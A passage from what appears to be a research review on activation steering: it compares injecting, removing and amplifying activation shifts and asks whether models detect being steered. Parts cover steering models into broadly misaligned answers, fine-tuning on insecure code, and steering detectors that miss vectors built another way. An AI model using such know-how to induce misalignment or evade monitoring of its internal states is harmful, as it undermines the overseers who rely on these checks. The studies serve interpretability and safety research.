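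Walsh and Barkett did run this test, and their direction failed it. They added the direction to Gemma's activations at lengths from 50 to 150 units, a range that includes the average difference of 137 units between the two versions of their risk prompts. The median change in the wager was zero at every length. The mean rose by 7 to 15 francs with positive vectors, but it also rose by 12 francs with a vector of −50, which should have lowered it. They tested a single layer, changed only one token at a time and reported no confidence intervals, so a small effect remains possible.

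In a rougher test, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open. Adding 100 units along the direction raised the share of "settled" labels from 14% to 20%, and subtracting 100 units lowered it to 12%. The direction may therefore affect how the model describes a scenario without changing how it bets, but the evidence is weak because some prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake.

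A failed injection can also mean that the researcher tested the wrong behaviour. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish the prompts in each of six pairs. One pair asked for an explanation suited to either a PhD researcher or a 5-year-old. The classifier for this pair was right 99% of the time in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and 100% of the time in one with 235 billion. Yet steering along the classifier's direction changed a composite score of the model's behaviour by less than 0.05. They conclude that the model encodes the audience without using the information.

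That conclusion seems too strong. They built the classifier from general knowledge questions but tested steering on school maths problems, where the audience may matter little. The added vector also had a length of 1 in every test, regardless of how far the prompts had moved the activations. That length was enough for some other states. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, steering along a direction for confidence in its own ability raised maths accuracy from 25% to 44%. But different directions can need different strengths. Also, the best direction for telling two prompts apart isn't always the one along which the prompts shift the activations most.

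Steering can also seem ineffective because its good and bad effects cancel out. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A classifier could distinguish these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions. The targeted ones had almost no effect on accuracy. One typical method changed it by −0.2 percentage points (interval −2.8 to 2.4).

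Liu's vectors still changed many answers. In three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of answers changed, but at least as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A temperature mismatch could explain why steering didn't improve accuracy, since Liu built the directions from answers sampled at 0.8 and ran the main tests at 0.1. In a test with both at 0.8, however, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on 300 questions ($p = 0.031$). Liu tested so many configurations that this single p-value is weak evidence of real damage, but the result gives no sign that matching the temperatures would have made steering work.

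A better explanation is that the classifier detects something that develops while the model writes. At the end of the prompt, it was right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% for chance. The signal may come largely from reasoning that has already gone wrong, in which case changing the activations along that direction wouldn't repair the text.

Positive results need the same scrutiny. Usman injected the activation difference between pressure and calm into two Qwen models and measured the probability that they chose a shortcut. The shortcut was always option B.

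| Model | No injection | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |

The larger model moved as expected and the smaller one moved the other way. Usman suggests that steerability may depend on scale, but also calls the test a pilot. Neither row is good evidence about what pressure does inside a model, because the test used only four prompts and added the vector at the last layer. Even if the results for all four prompts had moved in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would give $p = 2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$. A vector added at the last layer can do little except favour some next tokens over others, so this one may have changed the probability of the letter B without affecting the model's tendency to take shortcuts.

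### Remove the shift to see whether the model relies on it

Injection can show that a direction is able to control behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Similarly, a small electric heater can warm a cold room, but if the room also has central heating, the radiators may provide nearly all the heat on an ordinary evening. Finding out how much the heater contributes requires switching it off while leaving everything else on.

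For a prompt, this means keeping the cautious prompt and taking away only the shift it causes:

$$h_i' = h_i^B - \Delta_i\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The projection for each question then returns to its value under the neutral prompt, and the rest of the activation stays the same. A common alternative is to set the projection to zero. In the running example, that would also erase the 4.0-unit spread between questions, which is 20 times the direct shift. Any change in behaviour could then come from losing that information. When Li, Chen and colleagues deleted the whole component from Gemma-3-4B, roughly half of the actions changed, so they instead moved the component to its level in runs without an announcement. This reduced the gap in behaviour between good and bad news from about 0.51 to 0.45, while removing a random direction left the gap near 0.51.

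In Qwen3-4B, removal did much less. The gap between good and bad news was 0.313 without removal and 0.303 with it, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Removing similar directions at three layers closed only 1.8% of the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction can control the model's actions, but that the announcement's effect on those actions hardly depends on the direction.

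However, injection and removal give more similar results than this suggests when the injected vector is the size of the observed shift. If a prompt's effects add up, injecting one of them should change the behaviour by the same amount as removing it. In Qwen3-4B, the injected vector changed less than a tenth as many actions as bad news did, and removal closed about 3% of the gap. The two figures use different measures, but both suggest that this direction accounts for a small part of the announcement's effect. The results differ sharply only when removal is compared with injecting a vector several times larger than the observed shift.

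Injecting a shift and removing it can give conflicting results, even when the shift is the right size, if the effects of different signals aren't additive. Suppose a model gives a warning if either of two signals is present. Injecting one is enough to produce the warning, but removing one when both are present changes nothing. If the model needs both signals, injecting one alone does not produce the warning, but removing either one stops it.

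| Injection | Removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The shift carries part of the prompt's effect |
| Works | Fails | The direction can control the behaviour, but the prompt also acts by another route |
| Fails | Works | The shift is necessary, but works only together with something else in the prompt |
| Fails | Fails | The shift is a by-product, or the tests were too weak |

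Nadaf found a partial version of the second case in the reckless-versus-cautious subspace. Injecting this subspace into the original model at increasing strengths raised the share of broadly misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, above the 27.7% in a model fine-tuned on bad advice. But removing it from the fine-tuned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace made almost no difference. The subspace was therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour and, as far as this form of removal can measure, accounted for about a third of it in the fine-tuned model.

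If removing the shift doesn't change behaviour, the shift may still drive it. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed activations only at the token where the model chose its move, and at no more than three layers. The announcement's tokens were still in the context, so later layers could have recovered the information from them. To rule this out in the running example, the researcher would have to remove the shift at every token after the system prompt and at several layers, then confirm at a later layer that it hasn't returned.

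If removing a direction makes a model perform worse, the model may have relied on that direction, or the removal may have damaged it in other ways. When Liu removed the direction for long-reasoning errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Removing ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The direction therefore probably matters for answering medical questions, but this doesn't show that it causes the errors. Liu suggests that it may overlap with other directions the model needs, or that correct reasoning may depend on it.

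A direction that passes both tests may still not represent what its name suggests. Li, Chen and colleagues replayed fixed transcripts and swapped single sentences after the outcome was known. Swapping the earlier announcement reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes along their direction, while swapping the report of where the wind had carried the model reduced it by only 18%. The direction seems to track what the model was told in advance at least as much as what happened.

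### Amplify the shift to learn what it carries

A small shift may affect the text too little for a reader to recognise it, but multiplying the shift can make its content visible. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this with models finetuned on a single topic, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They used none of the finetuning data.

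The researchers then added a multiple of this difference to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, choosing the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When it was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee" instead. For most of the models studied, the steered answers closely resembled the training data.

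Minder and colleagues checked that they weren't reading too much into such examples by giving the results to a GPT-5 agent and asking it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With access to the differences and five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad topic in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

They also removed the shift by replacing the component along the difference with its value in the original model. The trained model then became worse at predicting its own training data and, in two of three model families, slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Doing the same along directions taken from random pairs of activations had almost no effect on average. The shift was therefore part of how these models had adapted to their training, although a change in text prediction doesn't necessarily mean a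 change in answers to users.

These traces may be unusually easy to read. Broad training on chats left few or no traces, and when the researchers mixed the special topic with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify the topic reliably. A shift caused by a prompt could also behave differently, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

In the running example, the researcher would average the activation differences between the two prompts, multiply the result by 5 or 10, and add it to the model's activations while it answers new questions under the neutral prompt. If the model hedges when asked for the capital of Peru, the shift probably encodes something like caution. If it starts discussing workplace accidents, the shift may mostly encode the topic. Amplifying the shift from a control prompt, such as the one about accident prevention, would help tell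 the two apart. The test can't show what the shift does at its original size, because the researcher chose the strength to make an effect visible.

### Don't expect every effective shift to be readable

Researchers sometimes try to interpret a shift by converting it directly into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The shift may still affect the output even if the result is a meaningless mix of tokens.

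*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with logit lens readings on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. The steering vector for each task was the average activation after correct examples of the task minus the average without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, across six models, adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, although the logit lens couldn't find the right answer in the unsteered activations at any layer. In only 3 combinations could the logit lens find the answer when steering didn't work.

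A more flexible classifier could identify the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so the limits of the logit lens partly explain why the answers seemed unreadable. Nadaf also reports the best result over many layers and strengths, which favours steering, and 10% is a low threshold. Still, some vectors with over 90% steering accuracy translated into incoherent tokens. Steering usually worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable in layers 28 to 32. Nadaf proposes that the vectors specify which task to perform and later layers work out the answer. A caution shift could similarly change how the model handles a question without pointing towards any particular cautious word.

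This doesn't contradict the failures in Walsh and Barkett, because the two studies tested different things. A vector for "give the opposite" and a direction that separates open losses from settled ones can both be real, while only the first affects the answer. So whether a direction can be read from the activations and whether it controls behaviour need separate tests.

### Choose a behavioural measure that can detect the effect

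Whether a small shift seems to matter can depend on how the researcher measures behaviour. A sensitive measure is the log-probability margin, which compares two fixed answers to the same question:

$$M = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q).$$

In the running example, $a^+$ might be an answer with a warning and $a^-$ a similar answer without one. The model reads both by teacher forcing, so there is no sampling noise. If the injected shift changes the margin by an average of 0.05, with a spread of 0.1 between questions, 32 questions are enough to detect it with 80% power. By the earlier calculation, detecting a change of the same size in a word's log-odds by counting the word in sampled answers would take thousands of answers.

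Nadaf's contrast between insecure and educational code appeared in the margin at the first training step, but not in the models' own answers after 375 steps. Another language model scored 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned across the runs on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% across the runs on the educational version, so any difference was in the opposite direction to the one in the margin.

The comparison of answers was probably too weak to find a small effect. Each run had 400 answers to just eight questions. For rates near 5%, even 400 independent answers per run would detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. Nadaf also found that the judging model used only about ten different scores, so the rate of misaligned answers depended largely on how often it gave one particular score.

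The margin can change without visibly affecting what the model writes, so it is not always the better measure. If an answer's log-probability rises from −200 to −195, the answer becomes about 150 times as likely, but the model will still practically never write it. The margin can also rise because $a^-$ has become less likely, so a report should give both terms.

In another of Nadaf's experiments, a log-probability did a poor job of distinguishing harmful training from harmless training. Training on a mixture of bad advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, and training on a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115. Of the judged answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad advice, compared with 1.0% after the harmless text. A log-probability is therefore good for detecting that something has changed, but showing that it is the change of interest requires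 control conditions and freely written answers.

Other measures can also hide an effect. Accuracy hid most of the changes in Liu's experiment because gains and losses cancelled out. A median wager can stay the same if the model prefers round numbers and a shift makes the next round number only slightly more likely. It is safest to record both the answer and the probabilities behind it, and to count changes in each direction separately.

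### By-products or early signs

Researchers disagree about how much attention small shifts deserve, and some regard them as by-products. Most of the information in a prompt leaves some trace in the activations, and there is no reason why the model should use every trace. Walsh and Barkett therefore argue that being able to read a representation is weak evidence that it affects behaviour.

Their study is among the better evidence for this view. The direction worked on new prompts, but the researchers found no link to the model's bets, either by checking for a correlation within pairs or by injecting the direction at about the observed size. The removal test in Qwen3-4B is stronger in one respect, because it measured how much the model relied on the direction rather than how it responded to an added vector. But both studies used small models and intervened at only a few places, so neither can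 rule out that the information affects behaviour elsewhere in the model.

The other view is that small shifts can be early signs of behaviour, or can add up to it. They can clearly help with prediction. The similarity of activations to the training context predicted which prompts would bring back suppressed behaviour. Nadaf's measurements at the first training step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins later moved, up to step 375. But most of that correlation reflected how easily each prompt's margin moves under any fine-tuning, and the harmless comparison data moved the margins as well.

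Small effects on individual moves can add up over a run. If each of ten moves in the maze had an independent 3.8% chance of changing, about a third of runs would contain at least one different move, and a single different move can put the model on another path. Training may also make a model depend more on a direction it already has. After Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to collect rewards in mazes, removing the direction at three layers closed 19.3% of the gap between good and bad news, compared with 1.8% before training. This result is suggestive at best, because it came from one training run and the intervals for the two absolute effects overlap.

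None of these studies observed a small shift from a prompt grow into a visible change in behaviour. Most of the positive results come from fine-tuned models or from injected vectors much larger than an ordinary shift. It seems more reasonable to treat a small shift as a by-product than as a cause until subtracting it, at its observed size, is shown to change the behaviour.

A shift can be worth monitoring even if it is only a by-product. Liu's classifier did not help correct wrong answers, but it could estimate which answers were unreliable. When the model answered only the 60% of test questions on which the classifier was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Altering the shift changes the behaviour only if the shift is one of its causes, but monitoring requires just a stable relationship between the two.

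In the running example, the researcher could test the early-sign view by removing the shift from only the first ten response tokens, letting the model continue under the cautious prompt, and counting warnings in the rest of the answer. If the early shift starts a process that builds on itself, later warnings should become rarer. If they stay as common as before, the prompt is producing them some other way.

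## Ask the model whether it was steered

A researcher can also look for an activation shift by asking the model whether anything has changed. Two rates measure how well this works, as they would for a projection or a trained classifier. The detection rate is the share of shifted runs in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted runs in which it does. Both are needed, because a model that always answers "yes" detects every shift but also raises a false alarm on every unshifted run.

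### Inject a concept and ask

Lindsey tested this with concept injection, in the same study where Claude models had to think about one word while writing about something else. Lindsey told the model that a researcher can insert "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" to the activations. This vector was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust", minus the average for other words.

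The vector stays on while the model answers, so the model could write about dust and then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence and then changed its answer. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming it, named the right concept and wrote coherently. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

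The 20% detection rate is slightly inflated, because it is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If 1% of conversations were steered, and a detector had a 20% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, only about 6% of the conversations it flagged would have been steered. Anyone who wants to use such reports for monitoring needs far more than 100 control trials.

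Lindsey also ran controls with random vectors and unrelated questions. The model reported none of the random vectors until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported 9 out of 100. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the main question. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of runs without an injection and 42% with one, and just 2 of 50 answers hinted at the concept.

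### Keep the transcript identical

A model can correctly report on its activations by inferring the answer from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in Ji-An and colleagues' neurofeedback work, where models predicted labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues built the labels from a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label, so the models may have been classifying the sentences rather than reading their own activations.

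Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, remove this possibility by using the same transcript with and without the injection:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processes a fixed user message and a fixed reply while the researchers add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
2. They keep the model's cache, which holds what attention will later read from those tokens, and remove the vector.
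3. They add a question about the injection and the start of an answer, "The answer is".
4. They read the probability that the next word is "yes".

This is the strict form of matched decoding. The model samples no text, so any difference in the answer must come from the cached activations.

When the prompt only described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. That change would be hard to detect from sampled answers, but it is a shift of about 0.4 in log-odds. When the prompt also included a text arguing that language models can introspect, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

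Accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct denials, is about 70% for that prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the 24 prompts reached 84%. It asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and contained a long passage of meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the text about introspection raised the false alarm rate to 97% and lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The detection rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a researcher should choose the prompt on separate data, as they would the layer.

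Random vectors of equal length raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. The injection hardly changed answers to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Some of the effect on the main question could therefore come from the injection disrupting uncertain answers in general.

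The design doesn't carry over directly to prompts. In the running example, a model asked whether it has been made more cautious can read the cautious prompt in its context. To test whether it can detect the activation shift, the researcher would have to inject the shift as a vector under the neutral prompt.

### Measure identification in bits

To answer "yes", the model only has to detect that something is different. To test whether its activations also carry information about what is different, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, gave the model a numbered list of them and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list several times so that a preference for one number couldn't produce the right answers.

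They scored the results with mutual information, which measures how much the prediction $\hat c$ reduces uncertainty about the injected concept $c$:

$$I = \sum_{c,\,\hat c} P(c, \hat c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c, \hat c)}{P(c)\,P(\hat c)} .$$

$I$ is zero if the predictions are the same whichever concept the researchers inject, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if they are always right. Across the 24 prompts, $I$ ranged from 0.52 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine options down to about six, to 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing them down to about three.

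An average in bits can hide large differences between concepts. With the best prompt, the predictions were right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread". Mutual information also doesn't penalize consistent mistakes, so a model that always mistook cats for bread and bread for cats would score the same as if it had named both correctly. Because mutual information can't be negative, chance alone can produce a positive estimate. The researcher can measure this baseline by shuffling the concept labels and recomputing the estimate.

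These figures come from a logit lens reading at layer 62 of 64, where the information was near its peak. It dropped sharply in the last two layers, so the figures are closer to a measurement of the activations than to the answer a user would see. The signal for "yes" followed a similar pattern, appearing around layer 48, well after the injection, and peaking around layers 58 to 62 before fading.

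### Train the model to detect steering

Fine-tuning can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts, mixed with random vectors, misleading prompts and clean runs. They then tested the models on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on clean runs. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% after training.

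The trained detectors work on fewer kinds of steering vector than these rates suggest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used ten other methods to build vectors for the same kind of concept, and gave them all the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of a method's vectors when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. The model had apparently learned to recognise the directions that one method produces, so it could miss a steering vector built another way.

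The training also reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a slightly weakened version of the training recovered some of the loss while preserving the model's ability to detect steering. Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. Vectors that pushed Gemma towards a wrong factual answer succeeded 39.6% of the time after training, up from 14.1%.

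### Compare injections with odd prompts

In most of these experiments, the model only has to separate normal runs from injected ones. It could do so by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying its activations as the cause. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial that works like a control prompt. In these trials, they inject nothing into the activations but include lines such as "You are obsessed with" a given concept in the prompt.

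When given only two answers to choose from, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 0% of normal runs, 10.9% of injected runs, and 48.5% of runs with an odd prompt. Measuring false alarms only on normal runs would therefore give a rate of zero, even though odd prompts trigger reports more often than injections do.

Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, "prompt manipulation". The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B chose each answer in one of the two versions of the test.

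| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added an odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model could detect that an injected run was unusual, but it attributed the injection to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. Its answers still carry some information, because it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an odd prompt. Much of that gap arises because the model often detected nothing odd about the prompt. The results also varied widely between concepts.

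This may not extend to Lindsey's result. Singh and colleagues used the layers at which each model detected injections most accurately, which were all among the first eight. In Llama-3.1-70B it was layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early passes through nearly the whole model, much like a change in the input, and may be harder to distinguish from one. Lindsey's best results came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-way test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

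Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They claim only that the model can report an intervention and something about its content, and concede that they have no evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's own states. They also haven't tested whether their signal distinguishes an injection from an odd input. But they argue that a general sense that something is odd could not pick one concept out of nine. They add that odd prompts also change activations, so a model that confuses an odd prompt with an injection may have access to the change but be wrong about its source.

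The first point is sound but limited in scope. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and that reading out a concept shows only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept this. A general anomaly detector, combined with a leftover trace of the injected vector, could produce all of their results.

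*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predates the three-way test and answers two older objections. The first is that some vectors just push the model towards "yes". If a single direction did this, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger detection, but in Gemma3-27B both did for 23.3% of the sampled pairs of easily detected concepts. The second is that the model claims a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. Detection persisted both when the prompt let the model talk about any concept and when it penalised mentioning one.

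They also found a plausible mechanism. Certain features in later layers make the answer "No" more likely. These features are most active without steering, and many weak signals from earlier layers suppress them when a steering vector is present, often whichever way it points. Setting the features back to their unsteered values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". But we would also expect a general anomaly detector to respond to disturbances in many directions, so the mechanism does not settle the question Singh and colleagues raise.

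A model may answer "yes" for reasons other than steering, such as an unusual prompt. For measuring shifts, this matters more than whether the model's answers count as introspection.

### Expect small shifts to go unreported

Detection depends strongly on the size of the injection. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 typically failed to detect injections at low strengths and did best at strengths 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the concept took over its output or the text became garbled. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and about 39% at strength 4. The trained version of Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections below strength 1 and over 90% by strength 2, even though its training had included injections at 0.5.

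Detection rates at high injection strength need a further check because Lederman and Mahowald count only coherent answers, and coherence falls as strength rises. If 40 of 100 answers are garbled and the model reports an injection in 30 of the other 60, the detection rate is 50% among coherent answers but 30% across all runs.

These strengths are large compared with an ordinary shift. Fonseca Rivera and Africa define strength 1 as the average difference in activations between a prompt about the concept and prompts about other things. If the caution vector in the running example is 10 units long, the direct shift of 0.2 units has a strength of 0.02, a hundredth of the strength at which the trained detector worked well.

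Their formula for how detectable an injection is explains the difficulty:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary between runs. If $v$ lies along one direction that varies independently of the others, the ratio is simply Cohen's d. For the running example that is 0.05, so a guess from that projection would hardly beat chance. The researcher can still find the shift by comparing 100 pairs of runs, but the model has one conversation and no neutral copy to compare it with.

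The formula assumes that the detector can estimate the expected activation from the prompt, which would narrow the spread. Even if the model predicted each question's neutral projection so well that only the 0.5-unit spread of the paired differences remained, the ratio would be 0.4 and the best guess would be right about 58% of the time. A shift would be easier to detect if it were in a direction where activations hardly vary, or if the model could read it from several directions at once.

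Besides being small, a caution shift would be a change in general disposition, which may be harder for a model to report than a concrete concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the difference between their model and a version fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. On average, this moved answers to questions about the injection by 2.0 points and answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by 16.6 points.

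Models may also deny a change by default. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A "no" is therefore weak evidence against even a fairly strong injection, and practically no evidence against a shift of 0.2 units.

If the researcher still wants to ask, the log-odds of "yes" will be far more sensitive than the answer itself. They could inject the caution shift while the model reads each of the 100 questions and a fixed reply, remove it before asking, and then subtract the log-odds measured in a run without the injection. Repeating this with other vectors of the same length and a few unusual prompts would show what else changes the log-odds. A consistent change would mean that the shift still has some effect on the model's report, even if the model says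 "no" all 100 times.
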